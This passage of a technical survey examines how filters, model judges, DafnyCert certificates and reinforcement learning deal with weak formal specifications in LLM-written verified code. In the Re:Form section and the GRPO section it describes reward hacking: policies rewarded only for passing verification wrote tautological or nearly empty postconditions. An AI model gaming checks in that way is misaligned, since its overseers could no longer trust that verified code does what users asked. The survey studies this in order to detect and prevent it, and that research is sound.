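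This method can catch weaknesses that the exploit model misses. For example, the search function should return the last position of `x`. For the array [5, 7, 5] and x = 5, the correct result is 2, but the wrong result 0 also satisfies the weakened specification. A single well-chosen wrong answer exposes the weakness, so nobody has to write a program that cheats on every input. However, each lemma covers only one input, so the method misses gaps that affect only untested inputs.

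A model acting as a judge receives the results of the lemmas and gives feedback for the next attempt. Bakšys and colleagues give the example of a method that should report whether a sequence is an arithmetic progression. Without these checks, the pipeline produced a specification with a precondition but no postcondition. With them, the specification required the answer to be true exactly when all differences between neighbouring elements were equal.

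Bakšys and colleagues used ATLAS to produce 2,751 verified programs, then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, a small open model, on them. On DafnySynthesis, a benchmark where the model writes the specification as well as the code, the fine-tuned model solved 65.8% of the problems within five tries. Without the pipeline's soundness and completeness checks, this fell to 58.4%. On DafnyBench, where the specifications are given, the checks made almost no difference (56.9% and 56.4% within ten tries). These results would be expected if the checks mainly improve specifications. But DafnySynthesis counts an answer as correct if it verifies and its specification is not trivial, so a weak specification can still count as a success. The researchers also did not report what share of the 2,751 specifications is weak.

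### When nobody asked for the program

The remaining pipelines have neither a source program to translate nor test cases to match. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses one model, the proposer, to invent Verus specifications and another, the solver, to write code that meets them. It starts from 274 problems derived from AlphaVerus's translations, which may include specifications that the critics wrongly accepted. Unlike AlphaVerus, it changes the solver's weights, by fine-tuning on verified solutions.

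An invented specification can be useless, for instance if every program satisfies it or no input meets its preconditions. It cannot be weak in the usual sense of leaving out part of a requirement, because it was not written from one.

The paper describes three filters for specifications. The pipeline extracts them from the proposer's output, removes duplicates, and checks that each is well formed. For the last step, it gives Verus the specification with a placeholder body, as in this example with an invented specification:

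```
#[verifier::external_body]
fn next(n: i32) -> (r: i32)
    requires n > 5, n < 3,
    ensures r == n + 1,
{
    assume(false);
    arbitrary()
}
```

The placeholder relies on `assume(false)` and on a marker that makes Verus trust the function without checking its body. AlphaVerus's string rules are meant to catch such shortcuts, but the shortcuts are legitimate here because the aim is to check the specification before any code exists. This check shows that the specification is valid, as Wilf and colleagues say, but not that it is logically consistent, which they also say. Verus proves nothing about a function marked as trusted, so the example above passes although no input satisfies its preconditions.

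Only 47.7% of the distinct specifications passed the check. Leaving it out made the solver's attempts use 2.1 times as much computation but did not worsen the results, because malformed specifications cannot be solved and so never reach the training data. The check therefore saves computation but is not a safeguard against trivial specifications. The paper describes no exploit or comparison model.

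The proposer's difficulty targets discourage trivial specifications to some extent. The solver makes ten attempts at each specification, and the share that verifies determines its difficulty label. The proposer sees labelled examples and must write equal numbers of easy, medium, hard and currently impossible problems. A specification that any program satisfies should be labelled easy, and only a quarter of the requests are for easy problems. However, the proposer controls difficulty only loosely, since the solver's average success rate was 55% on problems meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard. A specification can also be hard to prove and still leave most of the program's behaviour unspecified.

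Wilf and colleagues call formal verification a "sound, non-exploitable training signal". In an appendix, they make the narrower claim that verification is sound with respect to the specification. This may be enough for the system, because the solver has to learn how to satisfy a given specification. On human-written specifications from MBPP, another programming benchmark, the solver solved 25.3% of the problems on the first try, compared with 11.0% for the same model trained only on the original problems. This result does not show that the invented specifications are good examples of how to express a requirement.

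The system in *Formal Disco* (Poesia, Henniger and colleagues, 2026) has produced over 100,000 verified programs in Dafny, Verus and Frama-C, a verification tool for C. One group of model workers sketches programs inspired by random project descriptions from GitHub, a second repairs those that fail, and a third extends those that verify. A program succeeds if it compiles and verifies, and it need not implement the description that inspired it. The paper describes no filter on specifications and no rule that stops a repair worker from deleting a postcondition that will not verify.

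Poesia and colleagues recognise the risk that workers trained only on the verifier's feedback will learn to write simple programs. To favour unusual programs, they rank the successful ones by rarity on four features: the number of annotations per method, the size of the lemmas, the structure of the loops and the size of the method bodies. They score each program by its best rank on any feature and train on only the top third. This kept the programs varied and made them longer. However, the ranking does not measure what the specifications require, so a long method with an unusual loop can rank high even if its postcondition is always true.

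A later step probably removes some of these programs by accident. Poesia and colleagues build training data for writing proofs by stripping out the invariants and assertions and discarding every program that still verifies. A program whose specification requires almost nothing often verifies without these hints, so this step should remove many of the emptiest specifications. Programs that still need the hints, such as a search or sort with a weakened specification, remain.

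## Measuring how many weak specifications remain after filtering

The number of specifications a filter accepts is a poor measure of how many of them are weak. Suppose that 30 of 100 candidates are weak and a filter accepts 70. It may have rejected exactly the 30 weak ones, or it may have accepted 49 of the 70 sound ones and 21 of the 30 weak ones. In the second case, 30% of the accepted specifications are weak, the same share as before filtering.

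Evaluating a filter requires evidence that does not depend on the filter's own judgement. One method is to run the specification on inputs and outputs already known to be right or wrong. This tests whether it matches the user's intent, but only on a limited number of cases. Another is to prove whether the specification allows more than one result for the same input. The proof covers every input, but it does not show whether the specification matches the user's requirement.

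### Running specifications on contest tests

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had agents write Verus specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each problem, the agent filled in two predicates. `pre_spec` should be true of exactly the valid inputs, and `post_spec` should be true of exactly the correct outputs for a given input.

The site's official tests pair valid inputs with correct outputs, so they can only expose specifications that reject something they should accept. To find specifications that accept something they should reject, the researchers use *hacks*, which are inputs that contestants submit to break each other's submitted solutions. If the site rules a hack invalid, `pre_spec` should reject it. If the hack is valid and the attacked program outputs a wrong answer, `post_spec` should reject that answer.

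| Test case | Correct verdict | Average number per problem | Meaning of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid input | accept | 80 | weak: the code may do anything on this input |
| invalid input | reject | 21 | too demanding: the code must handle inputs that never occur |
| correct output | accept | 78 | too demanding: a correct program may fail to verify |
| wrong output | reject | 55 | weak: a program that gives this output may verify |

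Agarwal and colleagues call a precondition "excessively weak" if it admits invalid inputs. Such a precondition makes the whole specification harder to satisfy, so it doesn't cause incorrect programs to pass.

A Verus specification is a logical formula, which a computer cannot ordinarily run. The evaluator first inserts the test values and has Verus try to prove that the formula accepts them or that it rejects them. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator translates the formula into ordinary Rust and runs it. The following predicate, written here as an illustration, says that no element of `a` exceeds `m`:

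```
spec fn none_above(a: Seq<i64>, m: i64) -> bool {
    forall|i: usize| 0 <= i < a.len() ==> a[i as int] <= m
}
```

Its translation is roughly:

```
fn exec_none_above(a: &[i64], m: i64) -> bool {
    let mut i = 0;
    while i < a.len() {
        if !(a[i] <= m) { return false; }
        i += 1;
    }
    true
}
```

The `forall` has become a loop, which works only because `i` has lower and upper limits. A formula about all integers would need an endless loop, so agents must avoid such formulas. This restriction rarely makes a problem impossible. For at least 86% of the problems, one or more of the six models tested wrote a specification that passed every test.

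Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 77.8% of its specifications passing every test. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 57.8%, although 76.6% of its specifications passed the acceptance tests. Nearly a fifth of its specifications therefore accepted everything they should but also at least one invalid input or wrong output, which acceptance tests alone would have missed.

### What a model judge missed

Agarwal and colleagues also had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications. They gave it each specification with the problem statement and a few official tests. The table covers the 527 specifications that compiled.

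| Verdict of the judge | Passed every test | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| accepted | 310 | 49 |
| rejected | 26 | 142 |

The judge accepted 26% of the specifications that failed a test and rejected 8% of those that passed. Wrong specifications made up 36% of the total before judging and about 14% of the 359 that the judge accepted. These figures include specifications that are too demanding as well as weak ones.

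Agarwal and colleagues do not sort the 49 missed specifications by type of failure, so the judge's record on weak ones alone is unknown. Their case studies do show what kinds of error the models made:

- One problem asks for pairs of numbers with no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows the pair 3 and 6.
- Another asks for four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3-Codex required a rectangle but not the best one.
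- In a third problem, the input comes with a promise that all but at most one of the given rectangles share a point. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both left the promise out of the precondition, and without it nobody could prove a correct program.
- For a fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a needlessly complicated postcondition that rejected correct answers.

The first two specifications are weak. Both state part of the requirement but omit the hard part. A judge reading them would find nothing false.

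The tests can also miss errors, so some of the 336 specifications that passed may still be wrong. If so, a few of the judge's 26 apparent false rejections may have been right. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how many failures they would have found with fewer tests, and the number mostly levelled off after the first few dozen tests of each type. But the calculation uses only the specifications that failed the full set of tests, so it cannot show how many errors the full set missed.

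### Proving that a second answer is possible

The method in *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) does not need known answers. It defines a specification as *strong* if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and *weak* if it allows more than one for some valid input. This definition does not depend on the requirement. The tool produces a *certificate*, a Dafny file that anyone can check again, showing that the specification is strong or that it is weak.

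A certificate of strength calls the method twice on the same input and proves that the results are equal. For the `Largest` method from the first section, a simplified version would be:

```
method SameResult(nums: array<int>) returns (t1: int, t2: int)
  requires nums.Length > 0
  ensures t1 == t2
{
  t1 := Largest(nums);
  t2 := Largest(nums);
}
```

Dafny reasons about a call using only its specification, so it must treat the two results as any two values the specification permits. The proof succeeds only if the specification requires those values to be equal. If `Largest` didn't have the postcondition that `top` is an element of the array, the proof would fail.

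A certificate of weakness contains a second implementation that also verifies and an input on which its output differs from the original's. A failed proof isn't enough to show that a specification is weak, since Dafny may just need hints. For the weakened `Largest`, the second implementation could return the maximum plus one. DafnyCert looks for such programs by making small changes to the original code, keeping the variants that verify, and running them on generated inputs that satisfy the precondition.

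The simplest of these changes replaces the whole body with default values, such as `result := 0`. On a sample containing 431 weak specifications, this change alone exposed 69% of them. That is encouraging for AlphaVerus's exploit model, which also tries trivial programs, but the change missed nearly a third of the weak specifications.

Silva and colleagues applied DafnyCert to 3,910 verified methods from two public collections, Dafny-Synthesis and VeriEquivBench, and it certified 91.3% automatically. The researchers completed four more certificates by hand, and a Claude Sonnet 5 agent completed the other 336 at an average cost of $0.27. The agent's reliability matters little because a separate validator checks every certificate and rejects any that alter the original method or specification or contain an `assume`. The results still depend on the correctness of Dafny and the validator, and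 on an assumption that the preconditions of strong specifications are satisfiable, which the validator can only partly check.

In total, 587 specifications were strong and 3,323 weak. The high share of weak ones is not typical of model output, because the builders of VeriEquivBench set out to collect a strong and a weak specification for each problem. The comparison with the existing labels is more informative:

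| Collection | Who assigned the labels | Labels that changed | Strong to weak | Weak to strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny-Synthesis | human annotators | 20 of 218 | 19 | 1 |
| VeriEquivBench | a model, for each file | 618 of 3,692 | 315 | 303 |

Some of the VeriEquivBench changes arise because one label covers every method in a file. Among files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. One of them concerns adding rungs to a ladder. Its only postcondition is that the number of added rungs is not negative, so a method that always returns 0 verifies.

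The human annotators of Dafny-Synthesis did better, but they labelled 19 of the 51 certified-weak specifications as strong. Human review is therefore also an imperfect measure, although some of those 19 labels may be defensible if the task permits several answers.

### Several right answers, or a single wrong one

Consider a request to return any index at which an array has its maximum. A faithful specification is:

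```
method IndexOfMax(a: array<int>) returns (i: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures 0 <= i < a.Length
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] <= a[i]
```

For the array [4, 9, 9], the specification allows both index 1 and index 2. One implementation might return the index of the first maximum and another the index of the last. Both verify, so DafnyCert could certify the specification as weak, even though every program that satisfies it does what the user asked. If the user had asked for the *first* such index, the specification would actually be weak, because it allows the answer 2.

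Now add a postcondition that every later element is smaller:

```
  ensures forall j :: i < j < a.Length ==> a[j] < a[i]
```

The specification allows exactly one output, the index of the last maximum, so it is strong by DafnyCert's definition. But if the user wanted the first index, it requires the wrong answer whenever the maximum occurs more than once. Silva and colleagues found a real case of such a mismatch in Dafny-Synthesis. The specification determined a unique result, but that result did not match the task description, so the annotators' original label of weak was more useful.

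Requests with several right answers are not rare. In the benchmark of Agarwal and colleagues, 92 of the 581 problems have more than one correct output for some inputs. Codeforces has checking programs that can recognise different correct answers, so a specification does not fail its tests for allowing them.

A certificate of weakness is still useful without such a checker, because it gives an input and two permitted outputs. A person can look at [4, 9, 9] with the answers 1 and 2 and decide whether both are acceptable. This is much easier than reading the formula, though it settles only that one difference. A certificate of strength gives no such pair, so a person still has to compare the one permitted output with the requirement.

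### From error rates to the remaining share

The formula from the first section gives the share of accepted specifications that are weak. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 candidates are weak and the filter accepts 87% of the 700 sound ones, as Clover did on its own benchmark with ten runs. It then accepts 609 sound specifications. If it also accepts 5% of the weak ones, 15 of the 624 accepted specifications are weak, or 2.4%. If it accepts 25% of the weak ones, which is close to the judge's error rate on Codeforces problems, 75 of the 684 accepted specifications are weak, or 11%.

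The same sum can be written with odds:

weak : sound after filtering = (weak : sound before) × α / (1 − β).

Here α is again the false acceptance rate and β the false rejection rate. In the second case, the odds of weak to sound specifications, 300 to 700, are multiplied by 0.25 / 0.87, or about 0.29. Eliminating false rejections would lower the weak share only from 11% to 9.7%, while halving the false acceptance rate would lower it to 5.8%.

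The share of weak candidates at the start matters just as much, and it varies widely. The hand review by Bursuc and colleagues gives one of the lower estimates, with about 9% of specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated. They reviewed only tasks that a model had solved, so their estimate is relevant to a user who keeps only verified programs. But the sample held at most 125 solutions, so the true weak share could be from about 5% to 16% through sampling error alone. The sample also drew equally on large and small sources. A model judge had already checked the translations, so first drafts may be worse. The faults also differed by language, with many of the weak Verus specifications coming from poor translation and some of the weak Lean ones from the original source.

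The next table keeps the pass rate at 87% and varies the starting share of weak specifications. The 38% row matches the average share of incomplete specifications that Qian and colleagues found among verified programs, and 60% is close to their result for Claude Sonnet 5 on C.

| Weak before filtering | Weak after, with 5% false acceptance | Weak after, with 25% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
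| 30% | 2.4% | 11.0% |
| 38% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| 60% | 7.9% | 30.1% |

A user can also start from a target and work out how accurate the filter must be. If 30% of specifications are weak before filtering, getting that share below 1% requires a filter that wrongly accepts at most about 2% of the weak ones. To show this with 95% confidence, the filter would have to reject every one of about 150 independent weak specifications. Few published test sets have that many of a relevant kind.

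Checking a random sample of accepted specifications is often simpler, because it directly estimates the share that are weak, without the starting share or the filter's error rates. If tests or careful reading reveal two weak specifications in a sample of 100, the true share is probably between about 0.2% and 7%. Estimating false rejections requires a second sample, drawn from the rejected specifications.

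### Planted defects and a model's own mistakes

These calculations depend on an accurate false acceptance rate, and most published rates were measured on defects that researchers planted in correct specifications. For instance, claimcheck caught 94.5% of the planted Dafny defects in its benchmark. The judge of Agarwal and colleagues caught 74% of the specifications that a model had got wrong by itself. The two tests differ in model, prompt, language and type of problem, so the gap doesn't prove that natural errors are harder to catch, but there are several reasons to expect a difference.

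Planted defects are often obvious, like the negated statements in the benchmark of Amster and colleagues. A model trying to write a correct specification seldom writes the exact opposite of the requirement. It is more likely to write a weak rule that looks right and holds in every correct answer, such as the rule that two numbers must not both be even. An agent that tests its drafts will also have removed many of the obvious errors before filtering.

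Natural errors are also more common on hard problems. The success rate of GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 73% on the easiest Codeforces problems to 27% on the hardest. A judge probably struggles with the same problems. Researchers who plant one defect in each program of a textbook collection get mostly easy cases, so they will overestimate how well a filter works when its weak specifications come mainly from hard problems.

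The measured rate of wrong acceptances also depends on the mix of defects in the test set. Suppose a filter wrongly accepts 2% of specifications with a missing postcondition and 40% of those with a subtly incomplete one. A test set with nine of the first type for every one of the second gives an overall rate of about 6%. If a model makes the two errors equally often, the filter wrongly accepts 21% of its defective specifications.

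Natural errors may be easier to catch in some respects. Many of the weak model-written specifications in VeriEquivBench were so empty that a constant satisfied them. Models are also inconsistent. In three runs over the Codeforces problems, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a correct specification at least once for 76% of the problems but all three times for only 35%. For the 41% it got right in only some runs, a check that rebuilds the specification from the requirement could reveal an error, because the new attempt would sometimes be right where the earlier one was wrong.

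The kind of error may also partly explain why claimcheck and *Mathesis* ranked back-translation and direct judges differently. No published experiment appears to have tested one filter on both planted and natural errors for the same tasks.

A user can avoid much of this uncertainty by building the test set from natural errors. The user takes the model that will write the specifications in practice and has it write some for tasks with good tests that include wrong outputs. The user then keeps the specifications that accept a wrong output or exclude a valid input, and counts how many of them the filter accepts. If it accepts 10 of 100, the false acceptance rate is probably between 5% and 18%. If 30% of candidates are weak and the filter accepts 87% of the sound ones, about 2% to 8% of the accepted specifications would then be weak.

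## How a weak specification can pass every consistency check

Many of the false acceptances described so far come from an error in one step, such as a judge overlooking an omission. But a consistency check can accept a weak specification even when every step works correctly. The check compares a program's docstring, specification and code with one another, and all three can agree on something the user did not ask for.

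### An omission shared by all three artifacts

Suppose a user asks a model for "the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty". The model returns the `Largest` method from the first section, which doesn't handle empty arrays. Its docstring is "Finds the largest number in a non-empty array", its precondition is `nums.Length > 0`, and its code starts by reading `nums[0]`. The code would crash on an empty array, which violates the user's requirement but not the specification. The specification is therefore weak, but it can still pass all six Clover checks.

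| Check | What happens to `Largest` |
|---|---|
| anno-sound | Dafny verifies the code, which has to work only for non-empty arrays |
| anno-complete | the model writes another loop that finds the maximum, and all five outputs match |
| doc2anno | the docstring mentions a non-empty array, so the model writes the same precondition, and Dafny proves both lemmas |
| anno2doc | the model describes the largest element of an array with at least one element, and the judge accepts this |
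| doc2code | the model again writes a loop that finds the maximum, and all five outputs match |
| code2doc | the precondition appears in the code as an `assert`, so the new docstring includes it, and the judge accepts |

The test inputs do not help detect a weak specification. For their own `maxArray` program, Sun and colleagues used [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], five negative numbers, three zeros, [5, 10] and [99]. An empty array would have violated the precondition, so they did not include one.

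Now suppose that the model rebuilds the specification from the user's own words instead of the docstring. It should write no precondition and two postconditions:

```
ensures nums.Length == 0 ==> top == -1
ensures nums.Length > 0 ==>
  (forall j :: 0 <= j < nums.Length ==> nums[j] <= top) &&
  (exists j :: 0 <= j < nums.Length && nums[j] == top)
```

Dafny can prove the preconditions equivalent only if `nums.Length > 0` holds for every array. It doesn't hold for the empty array, so the check fails. A judge that compares the user's request with a back-translation of the original specification could also detect that the −1 is missing.

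This example is the consistent form of class C7, which Sun and colleagues left out of their tests. Their probability model does not cover it either, because the upper bound on wrong acceptances applies to inconsistent pairs. Every pair here is consistent, so accepting them is not an error under the model's definition.

### Whether joint omissions are rare

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Clover cannot detect an error if the docstring, specification and code all miss the same edge case. They expect this to be rare because a model trained on a vast amount of human writing should usually understand a task as people do. They report not seeing it in their experiments.

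Those experiments were unlikely to produce such a case because in none of them did a model write all three artifacts from a separate request. People wrote the docstrings in CloverBench, and GPT-4 generated whole programs from them.

Clover's results on MBPP-DFY-50 show how much its checks depend on the docstring. In two of the faulty programs, the specification ruled out empty arrays, which the docstring allowed. The extra precondition probably made the proofs easier, because both programs loop up to `a.Length - 1`, which is −1 for an empty array. If a model had written the docstrings from these specifications, it would probably have repeated the precondition, and there would have been no mismatch to expose the fault.

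Research on code generation suggests that models repeat the same misreading fairly often. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each write ten programs for every task in several benchmarks. They counted the tasks for which all ten of a model's programs behaved identically on the test inputs and were wrong. This happened on at least 10% of the original MBPP tasks, about 3% or more of HumanEval tasks, and 18% to 32% of tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems. When the MBPP descriptions were deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the share was 23% to 55%.

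These figures are for code, not specifications, and some of the errors came from difficult tasks rather than misread ones. Even so, the figures make it hard to assume that joint omissions are negligible.

Sometimes the user's description omits the same requirement as the specification. One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimal numbers and strings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, but the developer's tests expected the largest integer. Comparing the specification with the task description would not reveal this error, because the description does not specify which of the two to return. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) classes a description as incomplete if it does not define the response to some possible kind of input. A check against such a description can find a missing requirement only if the description supplies that requirement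 or contradicts the specification.

### When the rebuilding model fills the gap

A weak specification can also pass anno-complete when the code is correct and only the specification is missing a condition. Anno-complete is meant to test whether the specification determines the program, but in practice it tests whether the program the model is most likely to write from the specification behaves like the original.

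Many programs may satisfy a weak specification, but the model tends to write the conventional one, as GPT-4 apparently did with the weakened sorting programs in CloverBench. The missing condition then comes from the model's knowledge of programming, so the specification looks complete.

The doc2anno check exposes a weak specification if the docstring is intact, because the model tends to write the full conventional specification and Dafny cannot prove the two equivalent.

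An unusual task should change these results. Suppose a user wants an array in increasing order, but with all zeros at the end, so that [3, 0, 1] becomes [1, 3, 0]. The code does this, but the specification requires only that the output contain the same items, with the non-zero ones in order. Given this specification, a model would probably follow convention and write an ordinary sort, which returns [0, 1, 3]. Anno-complete would then reject the weak specification, provided one of the test inputs contains a zero.

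But convention also affects the model that writes the program. If that model overlooks the rule about zeros, its docstring, specification and code may all describe ordinary sorting, and every check can pass. On unusual tasks, anno-complete should therefore catch more incomplete specifications, but omissions shared by all three should also become more common. Anno-complete's rejection of the weakened `return_seven` is consistent with the first prediction, but nobody appears to have tested either prediction on a collection of unusual tasks.

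Models do not always fill gaps sensibly. Bursuc and colleagues show a Dafny specification that uses a function that splits text into lines but never defines it. When a model translated the specification into Verus, it filled in default values. Code rebuilt from such a specification would be less likely to match the original by luck.

### Copied code, lenient judges and shared errors

A specification that merely restates the code repeats its mistakes. Suppose a user asks how many days a booking covers, counting both the first and the last. The code returns `last - first`, which is one day short, and the postcondition is `days == last - first`. Dafny verifies the code, and anno-complete passes because the model only has to copy the expression. DafnyCert would certify the specification as strong because it allows exactly one output. The error can be found only by checking against a text that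 keeps the words "counting both".

A lenient docstring judge matters most when the equivalence lemma is unavailable, for example because a specification needs helper functions. A pipeline that drops the lemma for this reason depends on the judge to detect anything missing from the specification.

The generator and the judge may also make the same mistakes. Using a different model as the judge, which Clover does not do, removes only some of these shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger for more accurate models. A model whose answers were used to grade the others tended to overrate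 models less accurate than itself, because mistakes they shared counted as correct.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and calculated that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for equally correlated votes gives the same result. With *n* judges and an average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

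n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

### Keeping the requirement fixed

The best protection against a joint omission is a requirement the generator cannot change. The pipeline should save the user's request before generation starts and give that text to the rebuilding model and the judge. Any docstring the generator writes is then another artifact to check. Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, has this structure, since its judge compares the back-translation with a requirement supplied from outside.

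Test inputs should also come from the requirement, and the pipeline should report any that the precondition excludes. In the `Largest` example, a test generator that discards inputs forbidden by the precondition would discard the empty array, the one input that exposes the omission.

It also helps if the user adds examples to the request. Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on underspecified HumanEval descriptions that included sample inputs and outputs. Its first-try success rate was 5 percentage points lower than with the original descriptions, compared with a drop of 36 to 67 points on the altered MBPP descriptions. The benchmarks differ in other ways, but Richter and Papadakis attribute the smaller loss partly to the examples.

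Using different models for generation, reconstruction and judging is worthwhile, but the benefit may be modest. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often on the Helm leaderboard than models from different companies. On a second leaderboard of 349 models, the difference was about 7 points, and a shared architecture added another 8. These were general-knowledge questions, so the figures for specifications could differ.

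Exact equivalence tests are better than a judge when the verifier can complete the proofs, because they do not overlook a condition that only one side omits. But they cannot detect a condition that is missing from both sides. The same lemma accepts `Largest` when doc2anno starts from the docstring and rejects it when doc2anno starts from the user's request. Changing the starting text therefore matters more here than improving the equivalence test.

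### When independent readings help

If each reconstruction starts from the requirement, several reconstructions, even imperfect ones, are less likely to share an error than one model is to make it. This is an argument for consistency checks.

Suppose a model omits a stated condition from 10% of its specifications. If a second model with the same error rate reads the requirement and its errors are independent of the first model's, both will omit the condition only 1% of the time. If the second model misses the condition in 60% of the cases where the first one did, both will omit it 6% of the time. But if the second model reads only a docstring that already lacks the condition, both will omit it close to 10% of the time, however different the two models are.

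*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 study by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programmers independently implemented the same specification and their programs often failed on the same inputs. This time, agents from several companies wrote 48 programs that passed an initial screen, and the researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common fault was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

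Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one member of a group made, but it could not correct a mistake shared by two. Programs from different agents also shared mistakes. Among pairs in which both programs had some failures, 87 of 158 pairs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 from the same agent.

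All these programs came from the same original document, so each agent could have noticed what another missed. Repeated samples from one model are weaker evidence, even when they all start from the requirement. If ten samples agree, the model could still give a different reading up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence by the method of Richter and Papadakis. Lowering this bound to 1% would take about 300 agreeing samples, and they would show only that the model is consistent.

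For the same reason, a system should not wait for sampled programs to disagree before it asks the user a question. Richter and Papadakis simulated a system that does wait, using GPT-4.1-mini and a second model that played the user and knew the intended behaviour. On ambiguous MBPP tasks, the questions raised the success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% for the original descriptions. By the end, the sampled programs agreed on every task, but the behaviour they agreed on was wrong for 48.7% of them. A pipeline could instead always show the user which inputs the precondition excludes. In the `Largest` example, it would ask whether the program may refuse an empty array.

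## Training a model against a specification check

A filter decides which specifications to keep and leaves the model that wrote them unchanged. Reinforcement learning also uses the check's results to update the model's weights, so that more of its specifications pass. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*.

At each training step, the policy writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a score, the *reward*. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the rest of its group. The *advantage* of answer *i*, with reward r_i, is

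A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 if a specification verifies and 0 if it doesn't, and a group of eight answers contains one complete specification that verifies, two trivial ones that verify, and five failures. Each verified answer has an advantage of about +1.3 and each failure about −0.8. The complete specification gets the same credit as each trivial one, so the two trivial ones together get twice as much as the complete one.

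This effect compounds over training. Suppose that a full specification verifies 30% of the time and a nearly empty one 95% of the time, and that the policy initially writes nearly empty ones in 1% of its attempts. If the verifier were used once as a filter, about 3% of the specifications it passed would be nearly empty. Suppose instead that each round of training reweights the two kinds in proportion to their average reward. The odds of a nearly empty specification then rise by a factor of 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2, per round. After four rounds, half of the policy's specifications are nearly empty, and after six rounds about 91% are. Real training takes smaller steps but moves in the same direction. A false acceptance rate measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of the rate afterwards.

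The same thing can happen without any change to the weights, as it did when `assume(false)` spread through AlphaVerus's prompts. It can also affect code, because when a policy has to write code for a fixed weak specification, a body that returns a constant may earn the reward more reliably than a real solution.

### Comparing with a reference specification

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) observed this in specifications for existing Dafny code. They gave each policy a program without its specification or any user requirement, and had it return the program with a specification added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the reference specifications, which people only spot-checked. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They first learned Dafny from 3,000 examples and then trained by reinforcement learning on another 4,500 programs.

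The first version of the reward gave credit for compiling and for verifying. The policies learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and to add clauses that are always true. One specification for a board game included `ensures "abc" == "abc"` and `ensures 123 > 122`. Another had a clause stating that every element of a list is a number, but the clause ended in `|| true`, so it holds for any list.

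Yan and colleagues responded with a *subset reward*, which a specification earns only if it is at least as strong as the reference. Let P be a precondition and Q a postcondition. Dafny has to prove two implications:

1. P_reference ⇒ P_new
2. P_reference ⇒ (Q_new ⇒ Q_reference)

The first requires the new specification to cover every input that the reference covers. The second requires the new postcondition to guarantee, on those inputs, everything the reference guarantees. For `Largest`, a specification without the clause that `top` is an element of the array would fail the second test. Clover's lemmas require equivalence, but here the policy may write a specification stronger than the reference.

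The table gives results for the smallest and largest models on 512 held-out programs, as percentages of first attempts. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Model and training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference | Verified only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before reinforcement learning | 33.6 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| 0.5B, verification reward | 92.8 | 20.7 | 72.1 |
| 0.5B, with subset reward | 65.8 | 30.1 | 35.7 |
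| 14B, before reinforcement learning | 62.9 | 34.2 | 28.7 |
| 14B, verification reward | 92.6 | 37.3 | 55.3 |
| 14B, with subset reward | 85.9 | 55.3 | 30.6 |

With the verification reward alone, nearly all the gain came from specifications that Dafny could not show to be as strong as the reference. For the 0.5B model, the verified share rose by 59 points and the strong share by less than 3. The subset reward reduced the number of verified programs but raised the strong share at every model size. Some specifications in the last column may be strong ones whose implications Dafny failed to prove.

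One of the paper's examples is a program that finds the cell marked `p` in a grid. The policy trained on verification alone wrote a specification that only required each coordinate to lie between −1 and the edge of the grid, so a method that always returned (−1, −1) would satisfy it. The policy trained with the subset reward wrote one that linked the result to the marked cell and also covered grids without one. Yan and colleagues call this second specification strictly stronger than the reference, but as printed it does not restrict results in which exactly one coordinate is −1, such as (−1, 5), which the reference forbids.

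The subset reward also gives a policy nothing for improving on Claude's reference, so when the reference is weak, a weak specification earns full reward. Still, on about 8% of the programs, at least one of 128 samples from a trained policy contained a postcondition stronger than everything in 128 samples from the model before reinforcement learning. This count needed a safeguard, because a policy could restate its precondition as a postcondition and appear to have found something new.

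### Rewarding the rejection of wrong outputs
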